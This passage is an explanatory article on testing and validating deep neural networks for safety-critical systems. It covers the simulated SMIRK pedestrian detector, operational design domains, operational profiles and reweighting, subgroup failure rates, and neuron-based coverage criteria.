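# Validating deep neural networks for safety-critical use: test adequacy, coverage of operating conditions and what testing leaves unproven

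## What it means to validate a neural network

A deep neural network (DNN) is a mathematical function built from layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and passes the total on, often after replacing a negative total with zero. For example, a network can take in a photograph as pixel values and output an answer such as "pedestrian". The weights are set by a training procedure, not written by a programmer. The procedure adjusts them over many examples with known answers until the network's outputs mostly match those answers.

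Validating a neural network means gathering enough evidence to justify relying on it for a stated purpose. Where a wrong output could injure someone, the evidence has to be strong, and most of it comes from testing. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) contrasts testing with verification, which aims to prove mathematically that a property holds. Testing can be used on networks of industrial size, which are difficult to verify, but it doesn't provide that proof, so somebody has to decide when the tests are good enough.

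### A pedestrian detector and its data

SMIRK is an emergency-braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the system and publishes its data and safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. When SMIRK's radar detects an object less than four seconds from collision, the software sends the current camera image to a DNN with about 7.5 million parameters, which draws a box around any pedestrian it detects. A second network rejects images that look unlike the training data. If the image passes that check and a few simple rules, the car brakes at full power.

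The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which designers intend a system to work. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately limited to single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

The team scripted 4,928 simulated scenes with a pedestrian and 100 with a plain shape such as a cone, then divided the images by who appears in them. Images of three adults made up the development data. Developers used about four fifths of this as the training set, to set the network's weights. They used the rest as the validation set, to choose settings such as how confident the network must be before its output counts as a detection. "Validation" here means tuning, which is much narrower than validation for safety. Images of two more adults formed the test set, used to check the trained model. A separate group of engineers then ran the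 model on images of a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker, which the developers had excluded from their own work.

Separating the data matters because a network can fit incidental details of its training examples and do badly on new ones. Developers can cause the same problem indirectly by choosing settings that happen to suit the images they check repeatedly.

Test accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the output is right, so it depends on how a right output is defined. SMIRK's developers count a detection as correct if the overlap between the predicted box and the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. By that rule the network found 134,948 of the 135,139 pedestrians in the test set, or 99.86%. For pedestrians within 80 metres, Borg and colleagues also report 96.0%, against a requirement of 93%. This figure is lower only because it is a share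 of all images, including those with no pedestrian.

The average also obscures the network's lower detection rate when the pedestrian touched the edge of the frame. The network missed 169 of these 778 images, for a detection rate of 78%. They make up about 0.6% of the test set but account for 88% of the misses.

### Where ordinary software testing loses its force

Testers of conventional programs rely on coverage, the share of a defined set of items, such as statements or branches, that the tests have exercised. A test adequacy criterion is a rule for deciding whether a set of tests is sufficient, such as "run every statement at least once". Such a rule is of some use when a programmer has written a separate branch for each situation, because an unexecuted branch is untested behaviour.

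A neural network's code has few branches. It mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions for every image, and the weights determine the network's behaviour. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that one randomly picked input reached 100% code coverage for most of the systems they tested. The same input activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, so they proposed counting activated neurons instead.

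Requirement-by-requirement testing is also difficult because some requirements are hard to specify. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. People can state some necessary conditions, but they also need examples to convey the category. A training set is a poor substitute for a specification because it settles only the cases it contains, with no guarantee that they represent the unlimited number of others a specification would cover. Partial rules can help software reject false alarms, although they cannot determine whether a shape at the roadside is a child. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) gives the example that if a pedestrian must be under nine feet tall, software can discard any taller "pedestrian". SMIRK has a similar rule that pedestrians do not fly.

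Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much of established practice would no longer apply. They took the methods recommended by ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, and weighted each by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods no longer apply. If a specification exists but nobody can interpret the implementation, three quarters of the verification methods no longer apply, but nearly all the testing methods still do.

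Neural networks are also harder to repair than conventional programs, where a failed test usually leads a developer to specific lines of code. A network's output depends on millions of weights, and no single weight is the faulty one. Developers can add examples and retrain, but retraining can change weights throughout the network. The earlier test results then describe a slightly different function, and inputs that used to pass may now fail.

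*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) reports on six workshops with partners in the Swedish car industry, including Volvo, that used camera-based animal detection as their example. Missing an animal risks a collision, and a false alarm risks a rear-end crash. Participants asked what "sufficient coverage" could mean for a DNN, whether a misclassification could be treated as a hardware failure with a target rate, and which accuracy measures belonged in the requirements. They also asked to what extent images from a car's camera could be used for a truck, whose camera sits higher.

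In the same project's survey of 49 practitioners, 29 said their organisations considered this kind of checking particularly difficult, and 10 thought their organisations were well prepared. The respondents came through the project's own contacts and LinkedIn groups, so the numbers are only a rough indication of views across the industry. SMIRK came out of a later phase of the project.

### Failures, faults and correct answers

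A failure is a wrong output on a particular input. A fault is the underlying cause of failures and is much harder to identify. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) pointed out in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* that this was already true of conventional software. Programmers identify a fault by the change that made the failure go away, but many other changes would have worked too, so two teams debugging the same program may list different faults. Frankl and colleagues preferred the term "failure region", meaning a set of failing inputs that one change fixes.

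Researchers on DNNs have settled on estimating the number of faults by grouping similar failures. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) clusters mispredicted inputs by their features and treats each cluster as one fault. *CAFD* (2026) uses the same approach, on the ground that raw failure counts are highly misleading because many inputs may fail for one reason. SMIRK's 169 misses at the edge of the frame look like a single fault by this method. The other 22 misses could be one more fault or a dozen. Clustering gives a usable estimate, but the count will depend on which features the method compares.

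Testing a network requires a way to tell whether its output is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour, and describes a human as the last resort when no automatic oracle will do. SMIRK's oracle takes little extra work because the pedestrian's position is already set in the simulator. Even so, the network was once marked wrong for drawing a box around a visible arm, probably because a stray pixel lower down had stretched the "true" box. People have to label real footage, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, by Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), describes collecting such labels as costly and labour-intensive.

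Two techniques can test a network without a label for each new image. Metamorphic testing compares a network's outputs on related inputs whose correct answers should match, such as a road scene and a darker copy of it. Differential testing, which Pei and colleagues used, runs several networks built for the same task and treats disagreement as a sign that at least one is wrong. In one of their examples, a driving network correctly steered left on the original image but steered right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker version. Metamorphic testing misses a mistake that the network makes on both the original and the altered image, and differential testing misses a mistake that all the networks share.

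### Hunting for failures and estimating their rate

Frankl and colleagues distinguish two goals of testing. Debug testing is meant to find as many failures as possible so that developers can remove them, so testers choose inputs that seem likely to cause failures. Assessment testing, which they call operational testing, is meant to estimate how often failures will occur in use. This requires inputs that follow the operational profile, the probability with which each kind of input occurs in actual use.

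For a network that classifies inputs, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, express the result as the probability of misclassification per input (pmi), the chance that the network is wrong on an input drawn at random from the operational profile. If the possible inputs were countable, one could write

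pmi = Σ p(x) · e(x),

where p(x) is the probability of meeting input x, and e(x) is 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The network determines e and the world determines p, so the same network has a different pmi in a different place.

SMIRK missed 0.14% of the pedestrian images in its test set. If one pedestrian image in ten in real use showed someone at the edge of the frame, and the miss rates inside and outside that group stayed the same, the overall miss rate would be about 2.2%, some fifteen times higher, without any change to the network.

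The two goals can also favour different tests when the aim is to improve a system. Take an invented program with ten failure regions, nine of which each cause a failure once in ten million inputs, and one of which causes a failure once in ten thousand. A debugging method that finds only the nine exposes most of the failure regions, but fixing them barely lowers the failure rate. Thirty thousand random inputs from the operational profile would probably reveal none of the nine, but would have about a 95% chance of hitting the tenth. Fixing that one lowers the failure rate to roughly one in a million. Frankl and colleagues construct cases in which each approach does better, and they warn that their comparison ignores how bad each failure is.

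Much of the disagreement about DNN testing comes from confusing debugging results with estimates of how often a network will fail in use. Pei and colleagues generated, on average, one error-revealing input per second for each network they tested. That is a strong debugging result, but it does not show how often a driver would meet such an error. It is also a mistake to treat a clean pass on a specially chosen test set as evidence of a low failure rate. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) observes that much DNN testing research resembles debug testing, and that its results need not relate to the accuracy users experience.

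*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) gives two reasons why people still test to find bugs rather than switching to assessment testing. A precise operational profile is often unavailable, and systems that demand high reliability need testing that finds rare failures too. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021) adds that the profile may differ from the training or test data and may change after deployment. Neither approach can show that no faults remain. *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, by Bertolino and Strigini, notes that for software generally, only exhaustive testing could show this. Nobody can test a network on every image a camera might produce.

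### Three questions to keep apart

Coverage describes how far the tests have reached the conditions that matter. To test the complete braking system, SMIRK's testers varied six conditions, including the pedestrian's speed, starting point and direction, which gave 2,430 combinations. They ran 25 of these, chosen so that every pair of values occurred together at least once. Coverage is complete by that criterion, although the tests tried only about 1% of the combinations. They could still miss failures that need three or more conditions at once, and the coverage figure doesn't show how common such failures are.

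To estimate how often a network will fail in use, the mix of test inputs has to resemble the mix it will meet there. SMIRK's test inputs weren't meant to. Its designers spread pedestrians evenly over a grid of speeds, angles and distances. They made half of the pedestrians adult men, because men account for 57% of pedestrian deaths in Sweden, though only 39% of the population. This is a sensible way to examine dangerous cases closely, but the 99.86% figure can't be used to predict performance on any actual road.

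A network failure does not always cause harm in the whole system. If the predicted box overlaps the true one too little, the test records an error, but braking would still be the right response. Errors also differ in what a driver can do about them. The driver can still brake when the system misses a pedestrian, but Borg and colleagues judged that the driver would have no chance to counteract hard braking triggered by a false alarm. The anomaly detector reduces false alarms but increases misses. In the independent tests, false alarms within 80 metres fell from 0.21% to 0.015% of images, while misses within 50 metres rose from 0.18% to 3.2%, still within the permitted 7%.

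Harm can also occur when the network makes no mistake. In all 25 simulated scenarios, SMIRK detected the pedestrian in the first possible frame and braked, but in two the car still hit the pedestrian. In one of these, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which left almost no time to slow down.

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, compared two ways of testing networks that steer cars. Offline tests ran the network alone on stored data, while in online tests its outputs controlled a car and so affected what it saw next. Many of the safety violations found online had not shown up offline. Large prediction errors offline, however, always led to severe violations online. In this study, a bad offline result was therefore a reliable warning, but a good one was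 much weaker evidence that the car would be safe.

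## Describing the conditions of use and how often they occur

SMIRK's designers could describe its operational design domain in one sentence, but a tester needs more detail. Someone has to decide how dark it can get before "clear daylight" ends and whether a road still wet from earlier rain is inside the domain, and estimate how often each condition will occur.

### From a description to a list of test cases

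Engineers usually start from a taxonomy, a ready-made hierarchy of attributes to work through one by one. ISO 34503, an international standard, provides one for automated vehicles (ISO, 2023). Its top-level headings are scenery (lanes, junctions, road edges and surfaces), environmental conditions (weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity) and dynamic elements (other road users and the vehicle itself). The definition of the operational design domain (ODD) has to be testable, so ISO asks for objective limits. Developers must also compare their test scenarios with the ODD to see how much of it they have covered. The standard does not cover test procedures.

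ISO distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD) from the target operational domain, which is the real conditions where the vehicle will run. It accepts that in practice no ODD definition will list everything that can occur there, so the vehicle needs a safe fallback for when it leaves its ODD. ASAM (2025), an association that writes standards for vehicle simulation and testing, has since released OpenODD, a format for writing an ODD as rules that software can read. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Volkswagen's commercial vehicle division has presented its use of the format for automated vans.

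German researchers developed a six-layer model for describing particular scenes. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) extended it from highways to city streets and fixed the definitions, because publications had assigned the same objects to different layers.

| Layer | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | Lanes, markings, permanent signs, traffic lights |
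| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, vegetation, guardrails |
| 3. Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Roadwork signs, covered markings, a fallen tree on the road |
| 4. Dynamic objects | Vehicles, pedestrians, animals, a tree as it falls |
| 5. Environmental conditions | Light, rain, wind, ice on the road |
| 6. Digital information | Whether a traffic light is red, radio messages, mobile coverage |

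Sorting conditions into layers helps testers decide what to leave out. Layers 1 and 4 are enough to test a function that plans the car's movements, but tests of a camera network must also include roadside structures and weather, because they change the image.

A layer model only sorts things into groups. In this field, an ontology is a formal description that also records each thing's properties and its relations to other things, such as one car driving behind another. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) builds an ontology for city traffic on top of the six layers.

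After listing the attributes, testers split each one into classes. Rain might be none, light or heavy, each defined by a measured range. An abstract test case combines one class from each attribute, and every possible input should belong to exactly one of these combinations. To make the test concrete, testers pick a value from each range. For example, if "fast" is defined as 50 to 150 km/h, they might pick 87 km/h.

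The number of combinations grows very quickly. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes a stretch of railway as three to seven sections, each with a class of length, a class of curvature and a bend to the left or right. Four classes of length and four of curvature give about 35 billion different tracks, not counting signals, cars or weather.

Some combinations of operating conditions hardly ever occur. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, used a tool that suggests which missing combinations would add most to a test set's coverage. They give the example of sunshine with snow and a rainbow. They say that engineers have to filter the suggestions by how likely they are in real life, which they can't work out from a list of attributes.

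### Adding frequencies

The operational profile supplies the missing likelihoods. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, gave a systematic way to work out a program's profile and divide development effort among its functions by how much people use them. For a neural network that processes camera images, the profile has to cover images instead of functions, and *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* notes that engineers may only be able to estimate it for groups of similar inputs. Abstract test cases are one way to form such groups.

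Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, notes that for automated vehicles, too, a description of the operational design domain (ODD) needs probabilities, not just a list of scenarios. The review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) covers 45 studies that searched a range of scenario parameters. Nine used realistic distributions, and the others assumed that every value was equally likely. This assumption is good enough for finding failures, but not for estimating how often drivers would encounter them.

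*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) assigns each general type of scenario an exposure, either a rate per hour or a share of driving time. It then assigns each specific version, with exact speeds and distances, a probability of occurring given that the general type has occurred. Multiplying the exposure by this probability gives the expected frequency of that version.

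A test set split off from the training data will often have the wrong frequencies too. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples* points out that developers normally collect balanced training data so that the network does well on every category, even if nobody yet knows how people will use it.

### One classifier, three accuracies

Wiesbrock shows with a small invented example how much the mix matters. A network labels 95% of cat photographs correctly and 85% of dog photographs. Its supplier promises a German customer 90% accuracy, and the customer asks two testers to check, using 1,000 images each. One picks 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94%. The other picks 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. One tester would accept the network and the other would reject it, although neither has made a mistake in labelling or arithmetic. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and with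 that mix the accuracy is

(4/7 × 95%) + (3/7 × 85%) ≈ 90.7%.

Either tester could have arrived at 90.7% without taking another photograph. They would measure the accuracy for each class separately, multiply it by the class's share in actual use and add up the results:

accuracy in use = Σ P(k) · a(k),

where P(k) is the share of class k in the operational profile and a(k) is the accuracy measured on that class. This amounts to weighting each test result by its class's share in use divided by its share of the test set. Each of the first tester's dogs would count about 4.3 times, and each cat about 0.63 times.

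Reweighting makes the estimate somewhat less precise. The first tester sampled only 100 dogs, and the weights magnify the effect of chance in which dogs were chosen. The standard error of the corrected figure is about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 images in the true proportions.

The method fails if a class has no tests. Suppose a third tester photographs only cats. Then there is no a(k) for dogs to weight. The tester knows only that the network gets 95% of cats right, so its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 54% to 97%. Wiesbrock therefore requires test data for every class that occurs with more than negligible probability. Leaving out the untested class and rescaling the other weights would mean assuming, without evidence, that the network does as well on dogs as on cats.

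### How finely to divide the conditions

Reweighting also relies on the dogs in the test set resembling the dogs in use. Suppose a third of dogs are black, and the network recognises 65% of black dogs and 95% of the others. Its average for dogs is still 85%. If a tester happened to photograph no black dogs, they would measure 95%, and correcting the ratio of dogs to cats wouldn't help. Black dogs need their own class, which makes up 3/7 × 1/3 = 1/7 of all images.

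Wiesbrock's rule, the uniformity hypothesis, is to keep splitting classes until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one. It then doesn't matter which images a tester takes from a class. "Pedestrian" is too broad a class for SMIRK by this rule, because its network missed 22% of pedestrians at the edge of the frame and about 0.02% of the rest.

Wiesbrock admits that testers can hardly follow the rule systematically with realistic resources, and advises modelling as finely as possible. Testers don't know where the failure rate varies until they have tested, and every split leaves fewer tests in each class. Retraining may also change where the network fails most often, so a division that suited one version may not suit the next.

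### A probabilistic model of a railway

Even a modest ODD has too many combinations of conditions to enter a probability for each by hand. Wiesbrock addresses this with the probabilistically extended ontology (PEON), which Wiesbrock and Jürgen Grossmann had already proposed in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024). The modeller supplies fairly simple facts about the ODD, and software calculates the rest.

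The modeller first draws the ontology as one or more trees. Weather branches into rainfall, visibility and wind, and each of these branches into classes. Dependencies between attributes can't form loops, because the software has to assign values in order. If two attributes seem to affect each other, the modeller looks for a common cause. For example, snow and a low sun often occur together because both depend on the season.

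Next, the modeller specifies the marginal distribution of each attribute, which is how often each of its classes occurs regardless of the other attributes. One example is how often it rains heavily in Germany, whatever the season. Weather services publish many of these figures. Wind speeds follow a Weibull distribution, so the modeller can enter that distribution and have the software calculate the share of strong winds.

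Treating all the attributes as independent would produce snow on hot days, so the modeller adds dependencies. Some are logical rules, such as no snow when it is warm. Others are tendencies, such as temperature rising towards midday and then falling. For these, the modeller sketches a curve and sets how closely the values follow it.

The software then looks for probabilities that fit the dependencies without changing the marginal distributions. Suppose it is cold 25% of the time, it snows 10% of the time, and it never snows when it is warm. If snow and temperature were independent, it would be warm and snowy 7.5% of the time. The rule reduces that to zero, so all the snow must fall in cold weather. That leaves 15% for cold weather without snow and 75% for warm weather without snow. The chance of snow when it is cold is therefore 10/25, or 40%.

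With more classes, many different sets of probabilities would fit. For a loose tendency such as temperature over the day, the software chooses the set that minimises

Σ p(t, T) · |T − F(t)|,

where p(t, T) is the probability of time t and temperature T occurring together, and F(t) is the temperature on the modeller's curve at that time. This keeps most of the probability close to the curve. Mathematicians call it an optimal transport problem, and standard tools can solve it. A noise setting can then spread the probability more widely around the curve, still without changing the marginal distributions. The result is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probabilities for each attribute depend on the choices already made for the attributes leading into it.

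To sample a test case, the software works through the diagram and draws each attribute at random. For the railway, it first draws the type of line, with a probability of 0.4 for freight lines and 0.1 for urban lines. It then draws three to seven sections of track, with long, straight sections more likely on high-speed lines. Other parts of the model add signals, roads that cross the track, a station, a wood, the weather, a train and two cars. Finally, the software picks exact values within each class and joins the track sections into a smooth line.

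The railway example shows that engineers can build such a model, but its probabilities are mostly placeholders. Wiesbrock uses uniform distributions in many places for simplicity and does not model drivers slowing down near a crossing. A research project called AI-LOK used a rudimentary version of the model to produce test cases for railway object detection, but the model has not yet been thoroughly tried on a specific AI system.

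The general idea has some experimental support. In *On a Systematic Test of ML-Based Systems*, Grube, Massah and colleagues (2024) compared PEON sampling with established methods such as combinatorial selection and found that the make-up of the test data significantly influenced the results. Wiesbrock, who took part in that work, concludes from it that even a rough statistical model is significantly better than combinatorial selection. The comparison concerns how representative the results are, and combinatorial selection may still be better for finding unusual failures.

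### Where the probabilities come from

Recorded driving is one source of data on how often conditions occur. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) searches recordings for combinations of labels, such as a slower vehicle ahead, and counts how often they occur per hour. The count is a fair estimate only if the recordings come from the conditions in the operational design domain (ODD). For example, data from a fleet that has driven mostly in summer can't be used to estimate how often roads are icy.

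Public statistics can fill some gaps. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes an earlier framework that compares test drives with figures from OpenStreetMap, weather services, traffic counters and accident databases. The paper notes that such methods treat real-world data as a reliable representation of actual conditions, assuming there is enough data to capture their variety.

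The estimated frequency of a scenario can depend heavily on the data source. In *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024), the rates for particular scenarios differed by two to three orders of magnitude between fatal and non-fatal crashes. The crash rate from a study of everyday driving was about ten times the rate of non-fatal crashes in the crash data. These figures differ because they count different things. An assessor who takes scenario frequencies from crash records will therefore get the frequencies among crashes rather than in driving as a whole.

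Usage records also have gaps. Zhao, writing about language models, warns that the records may contain few examples of important groups of tasks, and suggests collecting extra data on rare cases with serious consequences. When nobody can defend an exact frequency, an assessor can try a range of plausible usage profiles and see how much the result changes.

Experts have to fill the gaps in the data. Wiesbrock would use general statistical theory to estimate the shape of a distribution where he found no statistics. He also recommends showing future users simple animations of sampled scenes when agreeing on the model with them, so they can spot anything unrealistic.

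The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects to ask for evidence that data follow the distribution prescribed for the inputs. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) investigates ways to check this, including the chi-squared test, a standard way of comparing observed counts with expected ones. Such a check can't reveal a mistake in the prescribed distribution.

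### How much an error in the profile matters

When a failure rate is estimated by reweighting two classes, overstating one class's share shifts the estimate by the size of the overstatement multiplied by the difference between the two classes' failure rates. Testers who assumed equal numbers of cats and dogs would report an accuracy of 90.0% instead of 90.7%. The error is small because the network's accuracy is only ten percentage points lower on dogs than on cats.

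SMIRK's miss rate is much more sensitive to the profile because its network does much worse at the edge of the frame than elsewhere. When a network does well in almost all conditions, its failure rate depends heavily on how often the few conditions where it does badly occur. If those conditions are rare, their frequency may also be the hardest to estimate.

Two case studies of conventional software measured the effect of profile errors on reliability estimates and reached different conclusions. Both applied reliability-growth models, which use the failures found during testing to predict how often a program will fail. Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella (1996), in *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs. testing accuracy*, compared several models on a system with known faults, under various profiles. Errors in the profile did not heavily affect the predictions,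 although this depended on how accurately the software had been tested. Chen, Mathur and Rego, in *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, represented programs as randomly generated flow graphs and found that the error in the reliability estimates grew nonlinearly with the error in the profile.

Neither result carries over directly to neural networks, where accuracy can differ widely between classes. Zhao cites an evaluation in which the language model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension tasks and 55.2% on another. With that gap, misjudging the mix of tasks by ten percentage points changes the average score by about 3.6 points. Zhao notes that extra observations reduce sampling uncertainty but do not by themselves fix an unrepresentative profile.

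### Conditions that nobody listed

The effect of leaving an attribute off the list depends on where the test inputs come from. Images recorded in the field include unlisted conditions, in roughly the proportions of the place and time of recording. Test cases sampled from a model contain only what the modeller put in, plus whatever the simulator adds by default. Wiesbrock's railway model, for example, has no gradients. A detector that fails to recognise obstacles near the crest of a hill could pass every test drawn from that model, and the estimated failure rate would not reflect the problem.

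Failures can sometimes reveal a missing attribute. If the failed inputs within one class share a feature, as SMIRK's misses at the edge of the frame did, testers can add that feature to the list of attributes and split the class. This only works for conditions that appear in at least some of the tests.

### Groups hidden by the average

Even with a perfect profile, a network can have an acceptable average failure rate and still perform badly for one group. Wiesbrock imagines a system that is allowed to miss a person on the railway tracks in at most one case in 100 million. It misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly the permitted rate. Yet the system misses people with dark skin at twice the permitted rate, and 200 times as often as people with light skin.

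Small groups are even easier to overlook. If one pedestrian in a thousand uses a wheelchair, a network that misses every wheelchair user loses only a tenth of a percentage point of overall accuracy.

To remedy this, Wiesbrock applies the limit to each group separately. The tester fixes one attribute, such as skin colour, and uses the model to calculate the probabilities of the other attributes within that group. Test cases drawn from those probabilities give the group's failure rate. Each group needs enough tests to support the limit, which a single random sample is unlikely to provide. Ten thousand randomly chosen pedestrians would include only about ten wheelchair users. Testers can deliberately include more of them, report their results separately, and then reweight the results to calculate the overall failure rate.

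## Coverage measured on the network's neurons

A list of operating conditions contains only what its writers thought of. Some researchers have tried to measure coverage without a list, using what happens inside the network as it processes each test. They look for neurons that no test has activated, much as software testers look for lines of code that no test has executed.

### Counting active neurons

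The first criterion of this kind was neuron coverage. Pei and colleagues count a neuron as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. For a test set T,

neuron coverage = |{n : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / N,

where out(n, x) is the output of neuron n on input x, t is the threshold, the bars mean "the number of", and N is the total number of neurons.

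Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, give an example network small enough to work through by hand. It takes two numbers, u and v, and passes them through two layers of three neurons:

a1 = 4u + v, a2 = −2v, a3 = v − u

b1 = 2a1 − 7a2 + a3, b2 = 3a1 + 6a2 − 5a3, b3 = −a1 + 4a2 + 9a3

A neuron with a negative total outputs zero. Three test inputs produce these totals:

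| Input (u, v) | a1 | a2 | a3 | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | 11 | 2 | −4 | 8 | 45 | −3 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 | 12 | 8 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 8 |

With a threshold of zero, the first input activates four of the six neurons, so neuron coverage is 67%. The second input also activates b3 and the third activates a3, which brings coverage to 100%. These three tests satisfy the criterion whether or not the network's answers were right.

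Ma and colleagues (2018) proposed finer criteria in *DeepGauge*. For most of them, the tester first runs the training data through the network and records each neuron's lowest and highest output, which define its training range.

| Criterion | What the tests have to reach | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | Each of k equal sections of every neuron's training range | S / (k · N) |
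| Boundary coverage | Outputs above and below every neuron's training range | (U + L) / 2N |
| Strong activation coverage | Outputs above every neuron's training range | U / N |
| Top-k coverage | Every neuron ranking among the k highest outputs in its layer at least once | R / N |

Here S is the number of sections reached, U and L are the numbers of neurons that went above and below their ranges, and R is the number that ranked in the top k.

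Suppose a1's outputs in the small network ranged from 0 to 10 during training, and this range is divided into five equal sections. On the three tests, a1's outputs were 11, 0 and 1. The 0 and 1 fall in the same section, so the tests reached one of the five sections. The 11 is above the range and counts towards boundary and strong activation coverage. Researchers often use 1,000 sections per neuron, so a network of 10,000 neurons has ten million sections for tests to reach.

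### Criteria modelled on aviation software

Sun and colleagues wanted a stricter criterion that also covered how neurons affect each other. They started from modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which the avionics standard DO-178C requires for critical software. For a program that acts when "(A or B) and C" is true, two tests are enough to make each condition true once and false once, and to produce both outcomes. MC/DC also requires tests that show each condition changing the outcome on its own. To check A, for example, a tester compares a run where only A and C are true with a run where only C is true. Four tests are enough to check all three conditions this way.

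In the version for neural networks, each neuron is a "decision" and the neurons in the layer before it are its "conditions". Under sign-sign coverage, two tests cover a condition-decision pair if the condition neuron's total changes sign between the tests, no other neuron's total in that layer does, and the decision neuron's total also changes sign. Coverage is the share of all these pairs that the tests cover.

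The small network has nine neuron pairs between its two layers. Between the first and second inputs, a1 is the only first-layer neuron to change sign, and b1 and b3 change sign in the next layer, which covers the pairs (a1, b1) and (a1, b3). Any other two inputs change the sign of at least two neurons in the first layer, so they cover no pairs. The tests that reached 100% neuron coverage have a sign-sign coverage of 2/9, or 22%.

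Sun and colleagues define three more variants by replacing one or both sign changes with a large change in value:

- Value-sign coverage requires a large change in the first neuron, with no sign changes in its layer, and a sign change in the second neuron.
- Sign-value coverage requires a sign change in the first neuron alone and a large change, without a change of sign, in the second.
- Value-value coverage requires large changes in both, with no sign changes in the first layer or in the second neuron.

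The tester decides how large a change has to be.

Full sign-sign coverage guarantees full neuron coverage in the layers it applies to, because a neuron that changes sign between two tests must be active on one of them. Measuring it takes much more computation, because every pair of tests may need to be checked for every pair of neurons. Two layers of 1,000 neurons each have a million neuron pairs between them, and 1,000 tests form about half a million test pairs.

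Random inputs rarely change the sign of just one neuron in a layer, so Sun and colleagues calculate suitable inputs. Once the set of active neurons is fixed, a network of this type reduces to linear equations, and a standard solver can find the smallest change to an input that produces the required signs. On one small network for reading handwritten digits, this method achieved 99.7% sign-sign coverage, and 18.9% of the test pairs contained an adversarial example. An adversarial example is an input altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network changes its answer. But a common way to make adversarial examples is to search for the smallest change that alters the network's answer, so these failures may be due mostly to the search rather than the coverage criterion.

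### The original case for neuron coverage

Neuron coverage takes more inputs to reach its maximum than code coverage. In the fifteen networks that Pei and colleagues tested, ten random inputs activated 0.3% to 33.1% of the neurons. Even the full test set of 10,000 handwritten digits activated only 58% to 84% of the neurons in the three networks built to read them.

Which neurons were active also depended on what was in the image. In one digit-recognition network with 268 neurons, a typical image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, while two images of different digits shared 46. A test set missing one digit would probably leave some neurons inactive, and the coverage figure might reveal the gap.

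Pei and colleagues suggest that each neuron tends to detect its own feature. They imagine a network that distinguishes faces from cars, with one neuron for noses and another for the colour red. Random tests are unlikely to include a clown with a red nose, so testers could miss a mistake that depends on both neurons being active at once. Neuron coverage would not solve this problem, because an ordinary face and a red car would cover both neurons without a test of the clown.

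Full coverage is also easy to reach. Pei and colleagues' test generator started from 35 photographs and took less than a minute to activate every neuron in networks that classify general images, except in the layers that were hardest to activate. Few people would accept variations on 35 photographs as a sufficient test of such a network.

### Do test sets with more coverage find more failures?

Supporters of these criteria assumed that they do. Their usual evidence was that coverage rose when they added adversarial examples to an existing test set. But adding them also doubled the size of the test set, and larger test sets tend to have higher coverage regardless of what they contain.

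Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, checked this with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. A test set of 5,000 photographs had a k-multisection coverage of 58.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised it to 63.83%. Adding 5,000 ordinary photographs instead raised it slightly more, to 64.50%, even though the network classified over 90% of such photographs correctly.

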